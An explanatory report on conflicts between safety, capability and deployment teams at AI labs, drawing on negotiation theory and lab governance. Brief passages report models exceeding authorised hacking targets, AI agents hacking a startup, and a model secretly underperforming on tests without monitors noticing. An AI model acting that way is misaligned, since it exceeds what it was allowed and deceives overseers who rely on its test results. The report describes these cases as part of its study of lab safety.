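# How AI labs settle conflicts between safety, capability and deployment teams

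## Who are the teams, and what do they disagree about?

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the large general-purpose AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Three groups work on each major model. The capability team trains models to do more and do it better. The safety team tests models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and designs safeguards. The deployment team turns models into products and is responsible for launches, users and revenue. The groups depend on one another, but they disagree about what counts as safe enough, when to release a model and to whom, and who gets staff and computing power.

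These arguments matter outside the companies because governments leave much of the checking to the labs. Six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety, and to hire external auditors, by the end of December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Safety, capability and deployment are kinds of work, and a lab's departments match them only loosely. In its February 2026 report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic listed four teams that all do safety work. Three of them (Bio, Cyber and a newly formed one called Takeoff Intel) did testing, and the fourth, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised their findings.

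### One model from training to launch

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is unusually well documented. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, when staff train and test the model in sealed-off computer environments; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, when customers get it. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI published this description two months after Astra's launch, but it roughly matches the path Astra took.

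The capability team does most of the work in the research stage. It measures its success largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that anyone can use to compare models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, reports many benchmark results. For example, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, compared with 83.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

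The safety team starts work while the model is still being trained. Its basic tool is the evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of ability with 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Human virologists averaged 22.1%, and Astra scored 55.78%. To test behaviour, OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible hacking tasks and recorded how often they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

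Labs set out what follows from such scores in a safety framework, a set of published rules that link a model's measured abilities to the safeguards it must have. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which new requirements begin. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. At "Critical", it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that High abilities could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical ones could create unprecedented routes.

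Astra reached the upper threshold in cybersecurity, which a model can do by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. On 6 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had this ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This doubt was enough to trigger the threshold's duties, and OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, four weeks before any customer had the model.

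Internal deployment came next. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. This can still be risky even though outsiders can't misuse the model, because it may have fewer safeguards than the public version and staff may use it to build the next model, the most valuable task a lab has. For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model acts as people intend) that could block internal use altogether. OpenAI then restricted Astra's use for a period before making it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent.

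The deployment team carries most of the responsibility at public release. OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers, at $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $50 per million of output. In the announcement, OpenAI advertised that Astra did better than its predecessor on a test of operating a computer and took about 47% less time per task. It also warned customers that extra safety checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work. That is a problem for a deployment team, because a customer whose task has stopped sees only the interruption.

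OpenAI released Astra with a system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a lab publishes alongside a model. It amended the card on three dates in September, once to correct health scores that had come from a misconfigured test.

### What they disagree about

One number from Astra's launch shows why the teams can look at the same model and see different things. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. The announcement lists this in its second paragraph, next to the mathematics results, as a sign of progress. In the system card the same score is part of the case that Astra had become dangerous enough to count as Critical. (The card also has a caveat: Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training, which would inflate the score.)

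The teams disagree about three main things. The first to come up is evaluation criteria, meaning which tests count and what score should cause concern. In one biology test, Astra had to predict how small changes to a human protein affect its function, a stand-in for skills that might help someone design a new pathogen. OpenAI set the warning line at 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and called the choice difficult. Astra scored 0.40 and also fell short on three companion tests, so the overall judgement did not depend on this one line. But nothing in biology dictates 0.60 over 0.40, so a team that wants a stricter or looser regime can dispute the line while accepting all the measurements.

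Teams also disagree about release decisions, which cover whether a model becomes available, when, to whom and with what safeguards. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the product automatically passed certain requests about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for research and labs at Anthropic, called this "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and accepted that some legitimate scientific and security work would also get the weaker model. Safety and deployment staff can be expected to disagree on questions such as how much legitimate work can acceptably be sent to the weaker model.

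Teams also disagree over resources, which include computing power (usually called "compute"), staff and time. After its AI agents hacked the startup Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused one form of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that expanded monitoring used roughly a fifth as much compute as the activity it monitored. Researchers whose work didn't meet the new requirements had to wait. Speaking of the time needed to meet them, Amelia (Mia) Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said, "That's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads" (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

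### Facts, values and interests

Some of these disputes would end if the teams had more information. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, it asked specialists to rate how much the model would help someone develop a catastrophic weapon, from 0 (no more than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (a world-leading expert). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), two of the chemistry specialists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. They were judging the same model, so at least part of their disagreement is about facts and can be resolved with evidence from more raters, a better test, or an experiment with people of different skill levels. Part of it may also come from how each specialist used the model, which a better test could control for.

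Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Anthropic sells the general version of that model, Claude Fable 5.1, with filters that it knows will block some harmless requests, because it chose a wider safety margin. Suppose everyone in the company accepted the same estimates of how many honest researchers the filters turn away and how many attacks they prevent. They could still disagree about how many researchers it is worth turning away to prevent one attack. More testing won't settle that disagreement, because it is about values. Someone with authority has to choose, or the parties have to accept a rule in advance or find an arrangement that makes the choice less painful. Anthropic partly took the last approach by offering vetted organisations the same model with looser filters, under the name Mythos 5.1.

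Disagreements about interests arise because people are responsible for different results. The best evidence comes from outside the frontier labs. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Product teams there typically planned two weeks to three months ahead, while ethics staff wanted to plan much further. One interviewee complained that warning about possible harm was not the same as promising to add 20% to a team's main target by the end of the quarter. A scientist who joined a major product three months before launch recalled the message as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." No finding could have settled that disagreement. The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but these had not removed the problem.

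Changing what people are responsible for, or striking a bargain that gives each side something it wants, might help resolve a conflict of interests. Some of the interviewees had tried the first approach by setting joint targets with product teams. A manager has less to offer when people's interests lie outside the company, in shares or in a cause.

Real disagreements mix all three kinds, and the people involved have reason to misdescribe them. Someone worried about missing a quarterly target may say the evidence is too thin, and someone who would never release the model may say the test is unreliable, because those objections sound better in a meeting. One rough check is to ask each side, before a test, which result would change its mind. If no result would, more testing will mostly cause delay.

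### Where the teams overlap

The three teams don't have fixed positions, and much safety work also makes a better product. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in which a web page or document carries hidden instructions meant to hijack the model, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. A business that lets a model read its email will care about that as much as any safety researcher. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff relied on this overlap by presenting their concerns as matters of product quality. This helped with some concerns, but problems that fitted neither product quality nor regulation rarely got priority.

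Several of these staff saw their role as providing information and thought product managers should make the final trade-offs. One was frustrated that teams cut corners to move faster, but still said product managers should decide, since the model also had to benefit users and be cost-efficient.

Capability staff also have reasons to fear an accident. It could damage their own systems, and it can halt their work for weeks, as happened in the summer of 2026. At OpenAI, researchers share the duty of stopping research. The company's monitoring system sends its most urgent alerts to the safety, security and research teams together, and they have to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

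Safety and research also overlap in OpenAI's management. Soon after releasing GPT-5.6, the company placed its safety department under Glaese, whose job covers research too. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish newspaper report. That is plausible, but one executive now weighs claims that two might otherwise have argued over, and outsiders are less likely to hear about the disagreement.

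### What the public record leaves out

Evidence about these disputes comes from four kinds of source, and each tilts in its own direction.

Labs' own documents are the most detailed sources, and they can be candid. Astra's system card reports that the model, when told to underperform secretly on tests, could often do so without the company's monitors noticing. But labs write these documents after the decision and as "we", so a sentence beginning "we determined" doesn't show who disagreed. A system card also accompanies a release, so a model that the safety team stopped will usually have none. OpenAI did, however, state in November 2026 that it was holding back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. Stix and colleagues found an even larger gap in public information about internal use.

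Interviews give a closer view of daily work. Ahlawat and colleagues promised anonymity, which lets people speak freely but prevents anyone from checking a story against the other side's version. They recruited partly through personal networks, spoke only to people doing ethics work, and finished in July 2023. The interviewees' companies sold business software or ran social media. The pressures they describe probably exist at frontier labs as well, but it is hard to infer from this sample how strong they are there.

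One advantage of sworn testimony is that witnesses can be punished for lying. But it exists only where somebody sued or a legislature called a hearing, and the questions are chosen to suit the case.

Press reports tend to feature people who have left a lab or lost a dispute. KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* reports that in October 2026 three researchers said OpenAI had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading safety role there, told the same outlet that labs now measure the time between model generations in weeks. Neither account comes from someone who stayed and got what they asked for. A tester who requests another week and receives it has no reason to call a journalist. The known cases therefore make these disputes look more bitter than they usually are, and they can't show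 how often safety teams prevail. They may also understate the problem, since staff who expect to lose can drop an objection before anyone records it.

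## What does negotiation theory say about such disputes?

Negotiation theory studies people who want different things but need something from each other. Researchers developed much of it by studying unions and employers. An AI lab's teams differ from these in at least one important way, because workers can strike, while a safety team usually has to persuade an executive. But in both settings the two sides have to keep working together after the dispute, and each usually wants several things, which makes trades possible.

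### Four kinds of bargaining

In *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), Richard Walton and Robert McKersie divided negotiation into four simultaneous processes. *Negotiating Transformation* (Cutcher-Gershenfeld, McKersie and Walton, 1989) restates these processes and the tactics for each.

In distributive bargaining, two sides divide a fixed amount, so one side's gain is the other's loss. If a lab has 1,000 chips free this month, every chip used for evaluations is unavailable for training. Each side tries to gain power and to convince the other that it is powerful. For instance, a head of training might mention that the chief executive has already promised investors the next model.

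In integrative bargaining, the two sides look for an agreement that is better for both than splitting the difference. This depends on accurate information about what each side needs. In one case from the 1989 paper, Xerox planned to subcontract about 150 jobs. The union answered that it couldn't keep cooperating on an employee involvement programme while its members lost work. The two sides set up a study team of hourly employees and gave it six months to find savings. The team found more than the $3 million needed to keep the work in-house, but only by changing work rules, accounting principles and other things that management wasn't used to discussing with a union.

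Attitudinal structuring means shaping how the two sides of a negotiation regard each other, for example by building trust. It matters in a lab because the same people will negotiate again over the next model. Trust is easy to damage, partly because people misread one another. *Misperceiving negotiation counterparts* reports that people's bargaining positions largely determine how they behave, but their counterparts attribute the behaviour to personality. A tester who asks for more time on every model may look rigid to a launch manager, who may in turn look reckless to the tester, even though each might well argue the other's side if they swapped jobs.

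Intraorganisational bargaining happens within each side, as its members work out what they want. The name is confusing here, since a lab's teams all belong to one organisation. A head of safety who accepts a two-week delay, for example, has to defend it to testers who wanted six. Lipsky, Seeber and Avgar (2015), in *From the Negotiating Arena to Conflict Management*, extend the idea to rivalry between departments. At a US federal agency they studied, a deputy counsel promoted new procedures for resolving disputes, and some line managers resented these as a way of second-guessing their decisions. The deputy counsel eventually left, and the agency's commitment to the procedures weakened. A safety reviewer at a lab can easily provoke the same resentment.

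A move that helps in one process can do damage in another. By threatening to go to the chief executive, a safety team may win an extra week but lose its early, informal look at the next model. Relationships can deteriorate this way without anyone planning it. At the Maine Central railroad, the union rejected a proposal for large-scale early retirement, and management concluded that employees weren't serious about change. The dispute ended in a strike and a replacement workforce, which neither side had fully anticipated.

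Lipsky and colleagues object to how often people who borrow these terms treat integrative bargaining as good and distributive bargaining as bad. They argue that Walton and McKersie saw a spectrum, and that almost every real negotiation contains both. For example, two teams can find a release plan that suits them both and still have to settle who gives up the last percentage point of compute.

### Positions, interests and fallbacks

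Mary Parker Follett, an American writer on management, argued in the 1920s that people should look for solutions that satisfy both sides before they settle for a compromise. Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981) popularised the distinction between positions, which are what people demand, and interests, which are their reasons for demanding it. In the usual example, two sisters cut an orange in half, then discover that one wanted only the peel and the other only the juice.

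"Launch on the third" and "wait four weeks" are positions. The deployment team may need the date because a large customer's contract depends on it. The safety team may want four weeks because it hasn't finished testing whether the public could use prompts to get past the model's safeguards. Once both teams have explained their reasons, launching on the third to that customer alone becomes an obvious option. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, which looks somewhat similar, although it hasn't said whether its teams bargained over the stages.

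Some interests are hard to trade even when everyone understands them. Managers at an International Paper plant wanted to phase out extra pay for Sunday work to bring the plant's rate of return closer to its competitors'. The union treated this as a matter of principle because Sunday was a special day for families. Some safety staff probably feel the same way about releasing a model they consider dangerous.

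Whether a deal is possible depends on each party's fallback, which is what it expects to get without an agreement. A party will refuse any deal worse than its fallback, so the zone of agreement consists of the deals that both parties prefer to their fallbacks. Suppose the launch date is the only issue. The deployment team would rather appeal to the chief executive than accept a delay of more than three weeks, and the safety team would rather appeal than accept a delay of less than one week. Any delay between one and three weeks is then possible, and the distributive part of the bargaining determines where in that range they end up. If the safety team wouldn't accept less than four weeks, no date would suit both teams, however well they communicated.

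A tester who expects to lose any appeal has a poor fallback, so accepting bad terms or saying nothing can be the sensible choice. Inside a company, judging a fallback mostly means guessing what a particular executive would decide and how much that executive would resent having to step in. If both teams guess too optimistically, they may fail to reach a deal that would have left both better off.

### Routes to joint gain

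The psychologist Dean Pruitt described five ways for both sides to do better than a compromise.

- Expanding the pie means finding more of whatever is scarce. If two teams want the same chips, the lab may be able to rent more.
- In logrolling, each side gives way on the issues it cares less about, in return for concessions on those it cares more about.
- Nonspecific compensation gives one side what it wants and repays the other in some unrelated way. The safety team might accept an earlier launch and get two permanent posts.
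- Cost cutting also gives one side what it wants, but makes this cheaper for the other. A deployment team will mind a strict filter less if engineers can stop it from blocking so many harmless requests.
- Bridging drops both original demands for a new option that serves the interests behind them.

Teams that disagree about what a test will show can also make the terms depend on the result.

Most of these routes need more than one issue. In a review of the field, the psychologist De Dreu (2014) points out that negotiators can often create extra issues by breaking one into parts, separating the short term from the long term, or putting something new on the agenda. A dispute over whether to release a model can become a discussion of when, to whom and with how much monitoring. With more issues, the two sides are less likely to disagree on every one or rank them all in the same order.

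### A worked example

In a hypothetical negotiation over one model, a deployment team and a safety team have to settle the launch date, who gets access, and what share of the lab's compute goes to evaluations. Each team gives points to each outcome according to how much it wants it. The point values are invented.

| Issue | Outcome | Deployment | Safety |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Launch | On time | 50 | 0 |
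| Launch | Four weeks late | 0 | 20 |
| Access | Everyone | 15 | 0 |
| Access | Selected customers | 0 | 45 |
| Evaluation compute | 2% | 10 | 0 |
| Evaluation compute | 6% | 0 | 25 |

The obvious compromise is to split every issue by launching two weeks late, giving access to about half the customers and setting evaluation compute at 4%. If half of an outcome is worth half its points, deployment gets 25 + 7.5 + 5 = 37.5 points and safety gets 10 + 22.5 + 12.5 = 45.

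Logrolling gives both teams more than the compromise does. Deployment gets its way on the date, which is worth 50 points to deployment and 20 to safety. Safety gets its way on access (45 points against 15) and compute (25 against 10). They agree to launch on time, to selected customers, with 6% of compute for evaluations. Deployment scores 50, which is 12.5 points more than under the compromise, and safety scores 45 + 25 = 70, which is 25 more.

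Now suppose either team can appeal to the chief executive, who tends to protect launch dates. Deployment expects an appeal to be worth 45 points and safety expects 15, after allowing for the lost time and ill will. These are their fallbacks. Deployment will refuse the compromise, even if it looks fair, because it would get only 37.5 points. The table below lists all eight ways of combining the outcomes without splitting an issue. A team's gain is its points minus its fallback.

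| Launch | Access | Compute | Deployment | Safety | Product of the two gains |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| On time | Everyone | 2% | 75 | 0 | Safety refuses |
| On time | Everyone | 6% | 65 | 25 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| On time | Selected | 2% | 60 | 45 | 15 × 30 = 450 |
| On time | Selected | 6% | 50 | 70 | 5 × 55 = 275 |
| Late | Everyone | 2% | 25 | 20 | Deployment refuses |
| Late | Everyone | 6% | 15 | 45 | Deployment refuses |
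| Late | Selected | 2% | 10 | 65 | Deployment refuses |
| Late | Selected | 6% | 0 | 90 | Deployment refuses |

Three packages remain, all with an on-time launch. Which one should the teams choose? In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed an answer, starting from four conditions that a reasonable solution should meet:

- No other available deal is better for both sides.
- If the two sides are in identical situations, they gain equally.
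- Rescaling one side's points (doubling them all, say) makes no difference.
- Removing an option that the sides wouldn't have chosen makes no difference either.

Nash proved that the only rule meeting all four conditions is to pick the deal with the largest product of gains over the fallbacks. Here that deal is an on-time launch to selected customers with 2% for evaluations, which gives deployment 60 and safety 45.

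The 6% package has the most points in total. *PieArena* (2026), a project that tests AI systems as negotiators, calls the sum of both sides' gains the "total pie". The total pie is 5 + 55 = 60 for the 6% package and 15 + 30 = 45, or 75% of that, for Nash's choice. But the 6% package gives deployment just 8% of the pie, leaving it barely better off than appealing, while Nash's choice gives it a third.

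Comparing totals also requires one deployment point to be worth the same as one safety point, which nothing guarantees. If the deployment team had scored everything on a scale three times as large, the 2% package would have had the largest total. The products would all have tripled, so Nash's choice would have stayed the same.

How the chief executive tends to decide appeals therefore affects even the deals that teams reach without one. If the deployment team expected less than 38 points from an appeal, Nash's rule would select the 6% package instead. A veto would also affect the deal, but by improving the safety team's fallback.

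The example also shows how optimism can block a deal. Suppose deployment expects 54 points from an appeal and safety expects 50, because each thinks the chief executive is on its side. None of the eight packages then gives both teams as much as they expect from an appeal. They could still agree to set evaluation compute at 4%, which gives deployment 55 points and safety 57.5, but only if someone thinks of choosing an intermediate level.

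Economists disagree about whether a fallback should count in this way. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky argued in 1986 that if a party can walk away whenever it likes, that option matters only when it beats the deal the party would otherwise get. If both teams got nothing while talks dragged on, and had nowhere to appeal, the largest product would be 50 × 70 = 3,500, from the 6% package. That package already gives deployment more than the 45 it expects from an appeal, so on this view threatening to appeal should not get it a better deal. Nash's calculation with the 45 and 15 suits talks that might collapse at any moment, perhaps because an impatient executive steps in. Both situations seem plausible in a lab.

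Experiments have not consistently supported either the Nash solution or its rivals as predictions of what people do. Some participants choose a simple, obvious division.

### Creating value and claiming it

The 50/70 deal is easy to find when you can see both columns, but real negotiators see only their own. In *Manager as Negotiator*, Lax and Sebenius describe managers as constantly negotiating inside their own organisations. They argue that the moves that create value are at odds with the moves that claim it. To find a trade, someone has to reveal what they care about, and the other side can take advantage of that.

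Suppose the safety team truthfully says that limited access matters most to it. The deployment team loses only 15 points by agreeing, but it can pretend this is a painful sacrifice and demand the compute in return. Deployment then gets 60 points and safety gets 45, when they could have had 50 and 70. Next time, safety may protect itself by exaggerating how much it cares about the date, and deployment may do the same about access. Each team has a good reason to be cautious, but if every issue then looks equally important to both, they'll probably split everything. Deployment would get 37.5 points and safety 45, so both would do worse than if they had traded openly.

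One way around this is to make several offers at once. Bazerman (2003), in *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, recommends offers that differ a lot but are equally good for the side making them. The safety team could propose either an on-time launch to selected customers with 2% of compute, or a late launch to everyone with 6%. Both are worth 45 to the safety team. Deployment gets 60 from the first and 15 from the second, so its choice shows how much it needs the date without anyone having to trust its claims.

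Some evidence suggests that offers covering several issues help even when trust is low. Yao, Brett and colleagues (2024) combined earlier studies and found that negotiators who often made such offers achieved higher joint gains, even after allowing for how much information they shared. In a sample of senior managers, those with little trust in the other side used these offers more than those with high trust. This is encouraging for labs, where two teams may not be able to build trust before a launch.

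Bazerman also passes on a suggestion from Howard Raiffa, a founder of negotiation analysis, that negotiators who have reached a deal ask a third party to look for a better one. Either side can refuse the new proposal and keep the original. If two teams with no useful appeal had settled for 37.5 and 45, a third party who had seen both columns could offer them 50 and 70. In a lab, it would be hard to find someone who understands the model and doesn't report to either side.

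A neutral person may also notice things the parties miss. *They saw a negotiation* reports that observers with no stake were more likely than the negotiators to spot where the two sides wanted the same thing. In a further experiment, high involvement made neutral observers more accurate but observers who favoured one side less accurate.

### What experiments show about negotiators

The best-known mistake described in this research is the fixed-pie error, the belief that whatever is good for the other side must be bad for one's own. In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) ran two studies comparing negotiators' beliefs about the other party's interests with how well the negotiators did. In *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, their evidence for the error comes from numerical estimates, rating scales and what people said when thinking aloud.

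Most participants in the 1990 studies expected the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many learned otherwise while negotiating, mostly within the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. The studies distinguished two mistakes. In the fixed-sum error, people miss that the two sides have different priorities and could trade. In the incompatibility error, they miss that both sides want the same thing. The two errors were unrelated, so someone good at finding trades may still argue over an issue on which both sides agree.

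Bazerman cites a simulated negotiation run by Leigh Thompson to show how common the incompatibility error is. The two parties negotiated over eight issues and had the same preference on two of them, yet 39% of pairs failed to agree on the outcome they both preferred for at least one of these two. Many of those who did agree thought they had beaten the other side. In a lab, the equivalent might be protection against hidden instructions. Both teams want it, but a deployment manager who assumes that every safety request will slow the product down may resist it out of habit.

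*Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments and found that people often reach agreements that are worse for both sides than another they could have reached.

People also judge a proposal by who made it. In a 1990 study that Bazerman describes, Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked Americans about an arms reduction proposal. When the interviewer correctly attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% thought it dramatically favoured the Soviet Union. When the interviewer implied that it came from Ronald Reagan, only 27% thought it favoured the Soviet Union. Similarly, if a deployment team proposes a capability threshold, testers may assume it is too lax before they read it.

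*Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000) combines the results of 28 studies in a meta-analysis to test whether negotiators do better when they are nicer to each other. It compares two theories. Psychologist Morton Deutsch's theory of cooperation and competition predicts that negotiators who care about the other side's results will solve problems better and reach better joint outcomes. Dual concern theory, from Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin, adds that they must also be unwilling to give in on what matters to them.

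The results fitted dual concern theory. Negotiators who cared about the other side were less contentious, did more problem solving and reached higher joint outcomes than selfish ones, but only when their resistance to yielding was high or unknown. According to De Dreu, concern for one's own side was higher in these studies when negotiators had ambitious goals, good alternatives or people to answer to. Concern for the other side was higher when they expected to meet again or saw the other party as part of their own group.

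In the worked example, a friendly safety team that gives way easily might accept 65/25 and never discover that 50/70 was available. A team that is firm about access and compute but also wants the launch to succeed has a reason to look for it. The finding suggests that a lab that hires agreeable safety staff and gives them no goals of their own will get quiet meetings and poor agreements. The evidence is indirect, because the studies weren't about safety teams.

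Most of this research involves two parties, but labs have at least three teams. In Beersma and De Dreu's experiment, *Negotiation processes and outcomes in prosocially and egoistically motivated groups*, students negotiated a joint venture in groups of three. Groups rewarded as a team reached more integrative agreements than groups whose members earned individual rewards. Montgomery (2020), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reports a study in which negotiations among several parties did as well as those between two. According to the researchers, a larger group breaks the assumption of a fixed pie and so encourages cooperative strategies.

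Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996), in *Team negotiation*, found that joint profit rose when at least one side was a team rather than one person, because the parties exchanged more information and understood each other's interests better. But teams of friends judged less accurately and reached fewer integrative agreements than teams of people who weren't friends. A safety team might therefore do better to send two people from different groups than two who always agree.

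O'Connor (1997), in *Motives and Cognitions in Negotiation*, found that cooperative pairs tended to settle tradeable issues by sharing information, but that first offers largely decided the outcome on issues where both sides wanted the same thing. This suggests that a team that opens with a defensive demand can miss a shared preference even in a friendly discussion.

Many of the participants in these experiments were students, and researchers in such experiments usually tell each person exactly what every outcome is worth. A head of safety has no such information and may not know how much four more weeks of testing would achieve. Real teams also have years to learn about each other, or to grow suspicious. The fixed-pie error probably occurs in AI labs, since so many experiments have found it, but a figure such as 39% doesn't show how often.

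### What the points leave out

The worked example assumes that each team already knows how good every outcome is for it, but many disputes in a lab are about how good the outcomes are. If nobody knows whether a model can help someone make a weapon, the safety team can't sensibly decide whether limited access is worth 45 points or 450. If the teams bargain over the points anyway, they may overlook a question that an experiment could have answered.

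The example also treats everything as tradeable. If a safety team believes that no amount of evaluation compute could justify releasing a certain model, 25 points for compute can't make up for a bad release. A points table can show this limit only by striking out the packages that cross it. The example also leaves out the capability team, which may lose the compute the other two teams agree to spend, and any stake a negotiator holds outside the lab, such as shares.

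The most serious omission is harm to people outside the negotiation. The safety team's points measure what the team wants, which only partly overlaps with what protects the public. For example, some of the 25 points for extra compute may reflect a wish for a bigger team and more interesting research.

Suppose launching on time exposes the public to harm worth 40 points on the same scale, and four more weeks of testing would prevent it. The deal that gave the deployment team 50 points and the safety team 70 totals 120, but only 80 after subtracting the harm. Launching late on otherwise identical terms gives them 0 and 90, and harms nobody. If the points can be added up, the late launch is better by 10. But the deployment team would refuse it, and the safety team would willingly trade the four weeks away, because they are worth only 20 points to it. Better negotiating won't fix this, since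 the two teams have already found the deal that gives them the most points combined.

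## Who decides a release, and who can stop it?

If teams in a lab can't agree on a release, each team's options mostly depend on who makes the final decision. Labs usually let safety reviewers advise on a release but leave the power to veto it with executives or directors.

### OpenAI's three levels

At OpenAI, a release decision starts with a Capabilities Report, which gives the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and a Safeguards Report, which describes the protections and the risk that would remain. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest others. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI expects the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so it should look for a narrower launch or a better filter before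 it asks the company to hold a model back.

The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's decisions. A chief executive who dislikes the group's advice can therefore ignore it and appoint different members when their terms end.

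Still, the group has some power of its own. It approves the threat models, which describe how an AI model could contribute to severe harm, and decides whether doubtful cases need review. The company documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary that leaves out highly sensitive information, so they could find out if the chief executive overruled the group.

The Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, ranks above the chief executive. It can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision under the framework.

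These rules date from April 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, refers back to them for the details of who decides. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was coming. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI kept the committee's oversight role but wrote only that safety judgements "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. That could mean some stages go ahead without the group.

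OpenAI's safety department reports to Mia Glaese, but the status of the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, is less clear. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it still exists. This matters for release decisions because the advisory group can only judge evidence that someone has prepared for it.

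### What the 2025 restructuring added

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, which later controlled a business. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), which considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, lists them. Four affect releases directly:

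- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require measures to reduce risk, up to halting a release.
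- Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and can observe the company's board meetings.

The first term is unusual, because directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' money against the public purpose. It could change the decision about the hypothetical model from the previous section, where an on-time launch was worth 50 points to the deployment team and exposed the public to harm worth 40. If 30 of the 50 points are revenue and 20 are benefits to users, a director who counts everything compares 50 with 40 and launches, while one who has to leave out the revenue compares 20 with 40 and waits.

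In practice, directors have some room to consider financial interests. They could argue that the company needs revenue to carry out its mission, or that a less careful competitor would take the lead during a delay. The wording doesn't obviously rule out either argument.

The approval right is also hard to judge from outside, because OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". The restructuring terms give the committee oversight of model development and deployment, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI needs the committee's approval for, say, a risky training run.

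### Has the committee used its power?

The best evidence comes from Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the committee. In May 2026 he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed a model. He reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

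Since Kolter was under oath, it seems safe to conclude that the committee has delayed releases. His testimony doesn't establish which models were delayed, for how long, or whether the delays led to better safeguards. The lack of pushback might mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked them to give up much. Kolter testified two months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

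Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the capacity for its job. All its members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that anyone works full-time to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and by September it still had no chief executive. All the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sit on the company's board.

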